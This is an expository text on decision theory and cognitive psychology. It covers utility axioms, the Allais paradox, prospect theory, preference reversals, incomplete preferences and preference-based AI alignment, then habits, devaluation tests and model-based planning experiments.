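Bowers, who had earlier criticized Bayesian theories for being able to explain any result, also criticizes Centaur. He and his colleagues make three objections. They object first that Binz and colleagues did not severely test Centaur on the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. Second, nothing in Centaur corresponds to the basic limits of human minds, so it behaves implausibly in simple variations of experiments. Third, even if Centaur behaved as people do, it would still be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind, because successful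 prediction doesn't imply successful explanation.

The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* supports the second objection by reporting that Bowers's group found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times to be very different from people's. These differences matter a great deal if Centaur is meant to model how the mind works, because memory limits affect which strategies people can use. They would matter less if Centaur were only meant to predict choices in experiments like those in its training data, but Binz and colleagues described it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

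They had also suggested a use for Centaur that partly answers the third objection. A researcher can look for choices that Centaur predicts correctly and an explicit cognitive model gets wrong, work out what those choices have in common, and revise the cognitive model to account for them. Binz and colleagues did this for a task in which people chose between products using expert ratings, and arrived at a simple model that predicted choices about as well as Centaur did. Lake and colleagues used their tuned networks for much the same purpose in concept learning. In both cases, the revised model provides the explanation, and the network only helps researchers find it.

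Centaur is less open to the complaint that it can explain any result after the fact, because its settings were fixed before it predicted the choices of new participants. Its predictions could fail, and in one experiment a cognitive model predicted choices better. But Centaur's failures don't refute any particular claim about the mind, because its makers didn't build one in. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model of judgements about pharaohs' reigns failed, they could suspect a specific assumption, that students knew how long pharaohs reigned, and check it by asking them.

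The taxicab problem shows why psychologists need more than a good predictor. A network trained on thousands of answers to the original version would learn to predict 80 percent and would score very well, whether people ignored how many taxis were Blue or trusted the witness too much. If half the taxis were Blue, people would answer 80 percent under the first explanation and 96 percent under the second. A researcher needs to have both explanations in mind to know that this version is worth testing.

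## Choice experiments and the limits of utility functions

Bayes' rule describes what a person believes, but her actions also depend on what she wants. Economists can test the utility model of what people want without asking people how they feel, because a theorem specifies which patterns of choice fit the model.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. The version that Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, checked by computer has four axioms:

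- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery between A and C to one between B and C with the same probabilities, whatever C is.

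If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that she prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(x) × u(x) > Σ M(x) × u(x)

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x in L. The axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, as Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) state in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, another computer-checked proof. One reliable violation of an axiom is therefore enough to refute the model for that person.

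The proof also gives a way to find the numbers. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to staying at home. Let u(Rome) be 1 and u(home) be 0. By continuity, some lottery between Rome and home is exactly as good to her as Paris for certain. If that lottery gives a 70 percent chance of Rome, u(Paris) is 0.7. Independence lets us substitute this lottery for Paris wherever Paris occurs, so a coin toss between Paris and home is worth the same to her as a 35 percent chance of Rome and a 65 percent chance of home.

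The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, so the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The 0.7 could mean that she likes Paris nearly as much as Rome, or that she likes it much less and dislikes taking risks, since her choices between lotteries would be the same in both cases.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that violates independence. One can present his lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

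| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, but D over C, because the chances of winning are similar and D's prize is much larger. Writing u(5) for the utility of $5 million, and so on, the preference for A implies

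u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

The preference for D implies

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function over the three prizes yields this pattern, however much the person values money. This is because, as the table shows, A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A gives the same prizes as C, and B gives the same prizes as D.

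The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 people, or 59 percent, chose A and D. The sample was small, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain such a high figure. Anyone who maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent prefers either A and C or B and D, so she can choose A and D only by making exactly one mistake. If people make mistakes with the same probability e in both choices, they will choose A and D with probability e × (1 − e), which is never more than 25 percent.

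Allais did not regard the pattern as a mistake. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), he offered it as an argument about "the rational man", not about how real people behave. The statistician Leonard Savage disagreed. He had made the same choices when Allais first presented them to him, but changed his mind after arranging the lotteries by ticket.

A defender of expected utility can also say that "nothing" is a different outcome in B from what it is in D, because someone who draws ticket 1 in B has given up a certain million. Giving that outcome its own utility, r, removes the contradiction, but r may have to be very low. Let u(0) be 0 and u(1) be 1. Choosing D then requires u(5) to be above 1.1, and if it is 1.2, choosing A requires r to be below −1. The regret would then have to outweigh the benefit of winning the million. That may be true of some people, but a researcher would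 need evidence for it besides the choices themselves.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 keeps the idea of a weighted sum but changes both parts of it. For simple gambles, the value of a gamble is

V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

The function v gives the value of a gain or loss x, measured from a reference point such as what the person has now. It flattens out as gains and losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. If losses count twice as much as gains, for example, an even chance of winning or losing $100 has a negative value. The function π turns the probability p into a decision weight, which is higher than p when p is small and lower than p when p is large.

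The reference point explains why people may choose differently when the possible final outcomes are the same. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 Israeli pounds and to choose between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. They asked a second group to imagine having received 2,000 and to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84 percent took the certain amount, while in the second 69 percent gambled. A utility function over final amounts can't explain the difference. In prospect theory, the value function v is flatter for larger gains and losses, so a certain gain of 500 is worth more than half as much as a gain of 1,000, and a certain loss of 500 hurts more than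 half as much as a loss of 1,000.

The decision weights explain choices like Allais's. In another pair of problems, 80 percent of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Expected utility rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two functions. With their estimates, 4,000 has about 1.29 times the value of 3,000, and probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 have weights of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. If 3,000 has a value of 1, the gambles have these values:

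| Choice | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 3,000 or 80 percent chance of 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 25 percent chance of 3,000 or 20 percent chance of 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Kahneman and Tversky's original study used 20 two-way choices, from which they built 13 contrasts. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the same choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. They replicated 94 percent of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. They also found variation between countries and within individuals. The replication makes it unreasonable to dismiss the patterns as accidents of one time and place. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory's two functions, because the results equally support any other theory that predicts the same patterns.

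### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that used pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one well-known pair, a safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, for an average of $3.86. A long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50, for an average of $3.85. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. This is hard to explain with any fixed ranking of gambles, even one that includes decision weights.

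Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $3.50 to sell the safe bet and $5 to sell the long shot. Taken literally, her answers are circular. She prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and values $3.50 the same as the safe bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had produced the reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tried to eliminate the effect by, among other things, paying people according to their answers. A standard way to reward honest pricing is to draw an offer for the bet at random. If the offer is at least the seller's stated price, she sells at the offer, and otherwise she plays the bet. She does best to state the lowest price she would accept, because a higher one could lose her a good offer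 and a lower one could make her sell for too little. The reversals persisted and even seemed more common when money was at stake, though this depends on how one measures them.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested how incentives, repetition and feedback affect preference reversals, both in markets and outside them. According to Collins and James (2015), these treatments made reversals less common. One possible explanation is that people have stable preferences but need practice to express them. Another is that practice teaches people to give consistent answers, in which case their final preferences would partly be a product of the experiment.

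A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean that someone's preferences are circular. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added choices between each bet and a fixed amount of money. Suppose the amount is $4 and the person above has priced the long shot at $5. If she takes the $4 instead of the long shot, her price was too high by her own standards. If she prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, her choices are circular. Tversky and his colleagues found that overpricing the long shot was the main cause and that only about a tenth of the reversals they could classify were circular. One explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize.

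This makes the reversals weaker evidence against transitivity but a bigger problem for inferring preferences from behaviour. Choosing and pricing are supposed to reveal the same ranking, but they give different ones.

### Circular choices and changing minds

Tversky had looked for circular choices directly in 1969. He used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
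|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average winnings | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning drawn as a slice of a wheel. The slices for neighbours such as a and b look almost the same, so a person may choose the gamble with the larger prize. The difference between a and e is obvious, so she may choose e for its better chance. Someone who follows both rules prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a. Tversky selected eight people who had seemed prone to this pattern in a preliminary session and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of them usually made choices that formed such a cycle.

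People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Tversky had to decide what transitivity implies about frequencies. He required that someone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also choose a over c at least half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that someone with transitive preferences can violate this requirement.

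Imagine a woman who changes her mind between three rankings of the gambles X, Y and Z, holding each a third of the time:

- X, then Y, then Z
- Y, then Z, then X
- Z, then X, then Y

Suppose a person follows a transitive ranking every time she chooses, but the ranking changes from one choice to another. She could then choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, Y over Z two-thirds of the time and Z over X two-thirds of the time. She would fail Tversky's test, which requires her to choose X over Z at least half the time if she chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time.

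The same example suggests a fairer test. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the preferences "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". If a person switches between such rankings, the frequencies with which she makes these three choices can't add up to more than 2. At two-thirds each, they add up to exactly 2. If she made each choice 80 percent of the time, they would add up to 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her answers.

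Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of people or animals and concluded that many were consistent with transitive preferences that vary. Sampling error also explains some of the apparent circularity, since even 20 answers give only a rough estimate of how often someone chooses one option over another. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found, using a better statistical test, that only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly failed Tversky's criterion.

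The mixture model is quite permissive, and Michael Birnbaum has objected that its tests treat a person's repeated answers as independent. Still, the evidence for truly circular preferences is much weaker than the evidence against the independence axiom. Even without circular preferences, a person who switches between three rankings would need three utility functions.

### A search through theories of risky choice

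Researchers designed most of these gambles to elicit choices that violate expected utility theory, so they are useful for refuting the theory but not for judging how often it fails. By contrast, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Participants received a payment based on one randomly selected gamble.

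They also changed how researchers compare theories. Someone who tests expected utility normally has to pick a formula for u, and a failure may be the formula's fault. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network find the best u, subject only to the constraint that people weight utilities by the stated probabilities. They then relaxed the constraints step by step, trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. For expected utility, the probability of choosing gamble A is proportional to

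exp( η × Σ p × u(x) )

where η measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. The last column below gives the share of problems on which each model correctly predicted the majority's choice.

| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any weighting of probabilities as well | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | A choice between two utility functions and two weightings | 84.15% |
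| Unrestricted network | Any use of the information about both gambles | 84.81% |

Expected utility does well here, since the least restricted model beats it by only 3.4 percentage points. This is consistent with Allais's result, because a theory can be right about most of a broad sample of problems and still fail systematically on a particular kind. Whether a model predicts the majority choice is also a coarse measure of accuracy, because a model that predicts 55 percent for A counts as correct even if 95 percent of people chose A.

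The model's predictions improved most when the value it assigned to one gamble could depend on the other gamble on offer. If people evaluate gambles this way, assigning each gamble a single fixed value cannot fully describe their choices. The overweighting of small probabilities was also much weaker than in typical applications of prospect theory, partly because the problems covered a wider range. None of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory.

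An unrestricted network explains little, so Peterson and colleagues built the mixture model to find out what the network had learned. The model has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is steeper for losses. It also has two probability weightings, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. It selects among these based on features of the gambles, such as their best and worst outcomes, and separately handles pairs in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. After some adjustment to individuals, it predicted their choices slightly better than prospect theory did, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063. Expected utility and prospect theory may therefore each be approximately right for different problems.

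With amounts of data typical of earlier studies, theories designed by people predicted better than the networks did. Psychologists may therefore have settled on simple theories partly because they had too little data to test complicated ones. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network also predicted strategic choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did, in a dataset of over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games. Choices in these games depend on beliefs about the opponent as well as on values, so the result doesn't test utility functions alone.

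### Preferences with gaps

Experiments with two buttons can hardly test completeness, because participants have to press one whether or not they can compare the options. The usual case against this axiom is a thought experiment called the small-improvement argument.

Suppose a woman is offered one job as a music teacher and another as a lawyer, and after long thought prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding $500 a year to the lawyer's salary should make her prefer the legal job, because she prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one, which would be exactly as good to her as teaching. If she still has no preference after the raise, she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences have a gap. A utility function can't represent this gap, because it assigns each job a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

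Two scales, one for income and one for creative satisfaction, can represent her preferences. In this model, she prefers one job to another only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on one. The legal job might score (7, 3), the better-paid version (8, 3) and teaching (3, 8). She then prefers the better-paid legal job to the original, but neither version is comparable with teaching.

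A sceptic may reply that the person choosing slightly preferred teaching all along, by the equivalent of $2,000 a year, and couldn't tell. One could test this with repeated choices in similar cases. Under the exponential rule that Peterson and colleagues used, the odds of each choice depend only on the difference in value between the options. Someone who splits evenly between law and teaching, and takes better-paid law over ordinary law 99 times in 100, should therefore also take better-paid law over teaching 99 times in 100. If she still split almost evenly between better-paid law and teaching, the rule would be wrong about her, but this wouldn't prove that there was a gap in her preferences. Her liking for legal work might vary from day to day, which would affect her choices between law and teaching but not her choices between two legal jobs.

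In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

The standard worry about whether a gap in preferences is rational is that it leaves a person open to exploitation. The woman might swap the better-paid legal job for teaching, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap teaching for the original legal job, losing $500 a year for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen's reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers don't think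 rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill her gaps without breaking the other rules.

### Utility over whole histories

A defender of utility functions can accommodate all these findings by defining outcomes as whole histories, including every option the person saw and every choice she made. As with single acts, a function that assigns 1 to what she did and 0 to everything else then makes her a perfect maximiser. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not rule this out, because nobody faces the same history twice, so no two choices can conflict.

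Tversky's five gambles form ten pairs, so a person who chooses once from each pair can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choice. Only 120 of these agree with a ranking of the five gambles. If the person also maximises expected utility and her utility for a prize of x dollars is xʳ, with r fixed for each person, only 11 remain. For low values of r she ranks the gambles from e down to a, and as r rises the ten pairs change order one at a time. The last column gives the log-likelihood of a pattern that fits the theory, assuming that all the patterns the theory allows are equally probable.

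| Theory | Patterns allowed | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over whole histories | 1,024 | −6.93 |
| Any ranking of the gambles | 120 | −4.79 |
| Expected utility with u(x) = xʳ | 11 | −2.40 |

The theory about histories predicts choices no better than tossing a coin. If someone prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, the theory about rankings predicts her other six choices, including a over e, while the theory about histories predicts none of them. Tversky's experiment can't refute the theory about histories, because it is consistent with whatever the participants choose.

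It can be reasonable to define utility over histories. A person who wants to keep a promise cares about what she said last week as well as what happens today, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward function that scores each moment separately cannot easily express this. A utility function over histories can. It also makes some predictions again if the theorist restricts it in advance, for instance by assuming that only promises and regrets matter and that they matter equally in similar situations. Then the woman who avoids lottery B because she would regret losing a guaranteed million should also avoid other gambles that expose her to the same regret. But those predictions would come from the restrictions, and describing them in terms of utility would add little.

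### Preferences, values and the roles of AI systems

The dispute matters outside economics because many methods for making AI systems act in accordance with human values, known as alignment methods, learn from people's preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment. They report that 82 percent of these papers treat preferences as a stand-in for values, 87 percent use some form of utility maximisation and 79 percent neither define nor describe what they mean by values.

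These figures probably overstate how far the whole field depends on preferences. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite four influential works, all about learning from human feedback or training assistants with it. The annotators also agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value, not far above chance. Still, the sample includes many of the field's most cited papers, so the assumption is at least common among the most influential ones.

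Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the assumption that people maximize a utility function, with some random error, fails to describe people in three ways. First, people depart from the best choice systematically, not just at random, and resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, may explain these departures better than noise does. Second, a utility function gives every option a value, so it can't represent a person who is unable to compare two options. Third, a preference shows only that a person ranks one option above another, without the reasons. Someone may choose a film because it is funny or because it is beautiful, and the reason affects what she would choose next.

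They instead describe a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then tries to weigh these evaluations, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking results. In the choice between law and teaching, the two scores would come from the first stage and the gap from the second. This model can also allow for preference reversals, if naming a price and making a choice lead people to weigh the same considerations differently.

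The proposal is weak because it can accommodate almost any behaviour, as an unrestricted utility function can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the model as a research programme and do not fit it to people's choices. A test would need to measure people's evaluations separately from their choices, for instance by asking how honest and how kind each option is, and then use those evaluations to predict choices in new situations.

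They propose that developers align an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate, instead of with anyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It would help with a hard choice between careers without claiming to know which is better, and might refuse to help someone harm others, however strongly the user preferred it. They think current practice is closer to this than its terminology suggests. People who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy.

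Using negotiated standards avoids having to turn everything a person cares about into one number. A good assistant still has to model people, though, to work out what a particular user wants, and much of the disagreement about values moves into the negotiation over standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both points. They also say that reward functions can be appropriate in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost and a single score can represent the result.

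### What gambles reveal about values

Choices between gambles give researchers unusually strong control, because they know every prize and probability, can change one at a time, and can write down a theory's prediction before anyone answers. This control lets them establish that people violate the independence axiom and that the wording of a problem affects the answer. The experiments also measure individuals' attitudes to the bets offered, such as a consistent unwillingness to take fair bets on small sums.

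Choice experiments provide much less evidence about what people value than about how they choose between gambles. The prizes are nearly always money, and amounts of money are especially easy to compare. If a single utility function describes these choices poorly, it is unlikely to do better with friendship and freedom, but the experiments don't show how people weigh those. A choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it. Two people may both take a guaranteed million, one to stop worrying about rent and the other to avoid feeling foolish. Their choices would differ if the rent were already paid or if nobody would ever find out the result of the gamble.

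Choice experiments also leave out how people form goals, because the researcher decides in advance what participants can win. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out what to pursue before they can compare ways of getting it.

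## How people plan, form habits and invent goals

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses each action for the outcome it expects, but people don't always seem to do this. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) repeat the example of a professor who tries to enter his building through the doorway he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovations. His attempt looks like a habit, which most current theories define as a response that a familiar setting triggers directly. When he realises his mistake, he pursues his goal by turning towards another entrance.

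### The devaluation test

On an ordinary day, the professor would go through the same door whether he was acting from habit or for a purpose, so nobody could tell which it was by watching him. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test that tells the two apart. As *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then devalue the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. When they give the rat the lever again, pressing it no longer produces pellets, so the rat can't learn more about them during the test.

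If the rat now presses less, its pressing was goal-directed, because it must have known that the lever produced pellets and taken account of how much it currently wanted them. If it presses as much as before, its pressing was a habit. Rats press less after moderate training, but after very long training they press as much as before.

An expected-utility maximiser would stop pressing however long it had trained, because the pellets are no longer worth anything to it.

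### Attempts to create habits by practice

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that practice had the same effect on people. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they wanted no more of it. Those who had practised for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

De Wit and colleagues tried to make people form habits through extra practice in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and failed every time. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. The students' response rate to that wrist's signal fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2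 points for the other wrist, and the amount of practice made no significant difference.

The second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal, and the third used coins that could lose their value. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure. In one, people who trained for three days pressed the keys about 11,400 times on average, compared with 2,100 for those who trained for one day, but both groups cut back equally on pressing for the unwanted snack.

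Four laboratories then registered their analysis in advance and repeated Tricomi's experiment with more than 300 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, report no significant effect of longer training at any site. In a further analysis they had not planned, people with little stress seemed to become more habitual with practice, while people with a lot of stress seemed habitual from the start. That result is tentative and needs testing in a new experiment.

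People may still have strong habits. In all five of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, participants made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, but more practice did not make these responses more common. One possible reason is that practice strengthens habits, but people can override them when they have time to think.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for this with a different test. People learned which response went with each of four signals, then the researchers changed the correct response for two of the signals. People who had practised for four days made the old responses more often than people who had practised once, but only when they had very little time to prepare a response.

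In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test after training everyone identically for 1,440 trials over six days. In one test, 28 people had to change their response to two of the four signals. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right 89 percent of the time on the unchanged signals and 64 percent on the changed ones. With more than a second, they made the old response far less often. In the other test, 29 people learned that one outcome had lost its value and that they should not respond to the two signals that led to it. They held back about 83 percent of the time even when they had least time, and having more time didn't improve this. Time pressure therefore exposes old responses when people have to replace one action with another, but much less clearly when they only have to refrain from acting.

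People can also fail the devaluation test because they have forgotten which action leads to which outcome. In Rafei and colleagues' experiment, participants' knowledge of which signal led to which outcome fell from 93 percent correct in the first session to 79 percent just before the test. Someone who responds to a signal because she wrongly thinks it leads to an outcome she wants is acting sensibly on a false belief rather than out of habit. By contrast, *Kicking the habit* (2018) suggests that knowledge of the outcomes could have guided responses that had looked habitual in earlier work by de Wit's group, because the people who made them turned out to have that knowledge.

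Another test checks whether people stop responding when their action no longer makes the reward more likely. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this test also did not detect any effect of three days' training.

The evidence for habits is stronger in everyday life. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. They also cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, much longer than any of their experiments. An economist who inferred utilities from behaviour in the cinema alone might conclude that these people liked stale popcorn. A utility function could reproduce their behaviour by valuing stale popcorn more highly in cinemas, but it would not explain the habit.

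### The two-step task

The devaluation test classifies an action as either goal-directed or habitual. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues instead tried to measure how much planning and repetition each contribute to a person's choices.

On every trial, a participant first chooses between two Tibetan characters, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pair of pink options 70 percent of the time and to a pair of blue options 30 percent of the time. B does the reverse. The participant then chooses one of the two coloured options and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly throughout, so the participant always has something to learn.

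Suppose she chooses A, gets the blue pair, picks one and wins. If she simply repeats choices that led to a reward, she will choose A again. If she plans, she will reason that blue has become more attractive and that B is the better way to reach it. For instance, suppose she thought the best option of each colour would pay half the time, and the win raises her estimate for blue to 0.6. The planned values are then

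A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

so she should switch to B. The two strategies make opposite predictions after an unusual colour and the same predictions after a usual one:

| What happened after she chose A | Repetition favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (usual), won | A | A |
| Pink (usual), didn't win | B | B |
| Blue (unusual), won | A | B |
| Blue (unusual), didn't win | B | A |

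Researchers call the repeating strategy model-free, because it uses no model of where the characters lead, and the planning strategy model-based.

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as repetition predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the colour had been the usual one, as planning predicts. The researchers then fitted a hybrid model in which

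value of a character = w × planned value + (1 − w) × value from past rewards

The median w was 0.39. In the example above, if past rewards give A a value of 0.6 and B a value of 0.5, someone with this w would value A at 0.57 and B at 0.53, so she would tend to stay with A. The hybrid had the highest total log-likelihood, at −3,364, compared with −3,418 for repetition alone and −3,501 for planning alone. But it fitted significantly better than repetition alone for only five of the 17 people, so the case for a mixture is stronger for the group than for individuals.

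Brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. Signals in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions similar to those in people's choices.

### What participants thought the task was

The hybrid model assumes that everyone understands where the characters lead. A person with a mistaken idea of the task could plan sensibly and still appear to be just repeating choices that won. Suppose she thinks character A is lucky and improves her chances of winning whichever colour she gets. If she chooses A, gets blue and wins, she has new evidence that A is lucky, so she chooses it again. The analysis counts this choice as model-free, even though she used a model to make it.

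Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, therefore gave participants a story that explained the unusual outcomes. In one version, the characters were names of magic carpets that flew to one of two mountains, and wind sometimes blew a carpet to the wrong one. In another, people travelled by spaceship. In the full study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people given these more detailed instructions mostly planned and showed little or no sign of simple repetition. Their commentary, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, reports ample evidence that people often misunderstand the task, and that simulated planners with a wrong model could easily be mistaken for a mixture of planning and repetition.

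The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that fairly small changes to the task's design can make an agent that never plans produce the pattern researchers usually attribute to planning. A value of w is therefore only as accurate as the researchers' assumptions about how the person understands the task.

Motivation, as well as understanding, affects how much people plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and later versions reward planning more. Someone who rarely planned in the original version might have been saving effort because planning gained them so little, as resource rationality would predict. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) examined whether people can learn to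 adjust their strategy and concluded that the demands of the environment guide which one they use.

These results make it hard to treat 39 percent as a fixed property of human minds. There is good evidence that people can plan two steps ahead, but it is less clear how often they do so outside the laboratory, where they aren't given a story that explains the rules. The model-free part of the score may not measure habit either. De Wit and colleagues report two studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted.

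### Shortcuts in planning

Between full planning and pure repetition, a person can store part of the calculation. Momennejad (2017) considers people who remember which situations usually follow from each choice, but not the steps in between. Suppose someone has learned that the left-hand door of a building eventually leads to the café and the right-hand one to the library. If the café starts giving away cake, she can go left at once. But if builders reroute the corridors so that the left-hand door leads to the library, she will still go left for cake until new experience corrects her prediction. People showed this pattern in two behavioural studies, adapting better to changes in rewards than to changes in the sequence of events. This kind of memory might also explain the professor's mistake, if he still associated the closed doorway with reaching his office.

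Longer plans need other shortcuts, because the number of possibilities grows quickly. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. The first three moves alone can be played in 36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840 different sequences.

Their model of a player gives each position a rough score, based on features such as how many pieces are near the centre and how many lines of two or three the player has. It discards moves that score much worse than the best one, then looks more closely at the most promising line of play, including the opponent's likely replies. It repeats this before choosing a move. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as a person might fail to notice a threat. The model predicted players' moves and was consistent with their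 response times and eye movements. When the researchers fitted it to individuals, stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games people played on their phones.

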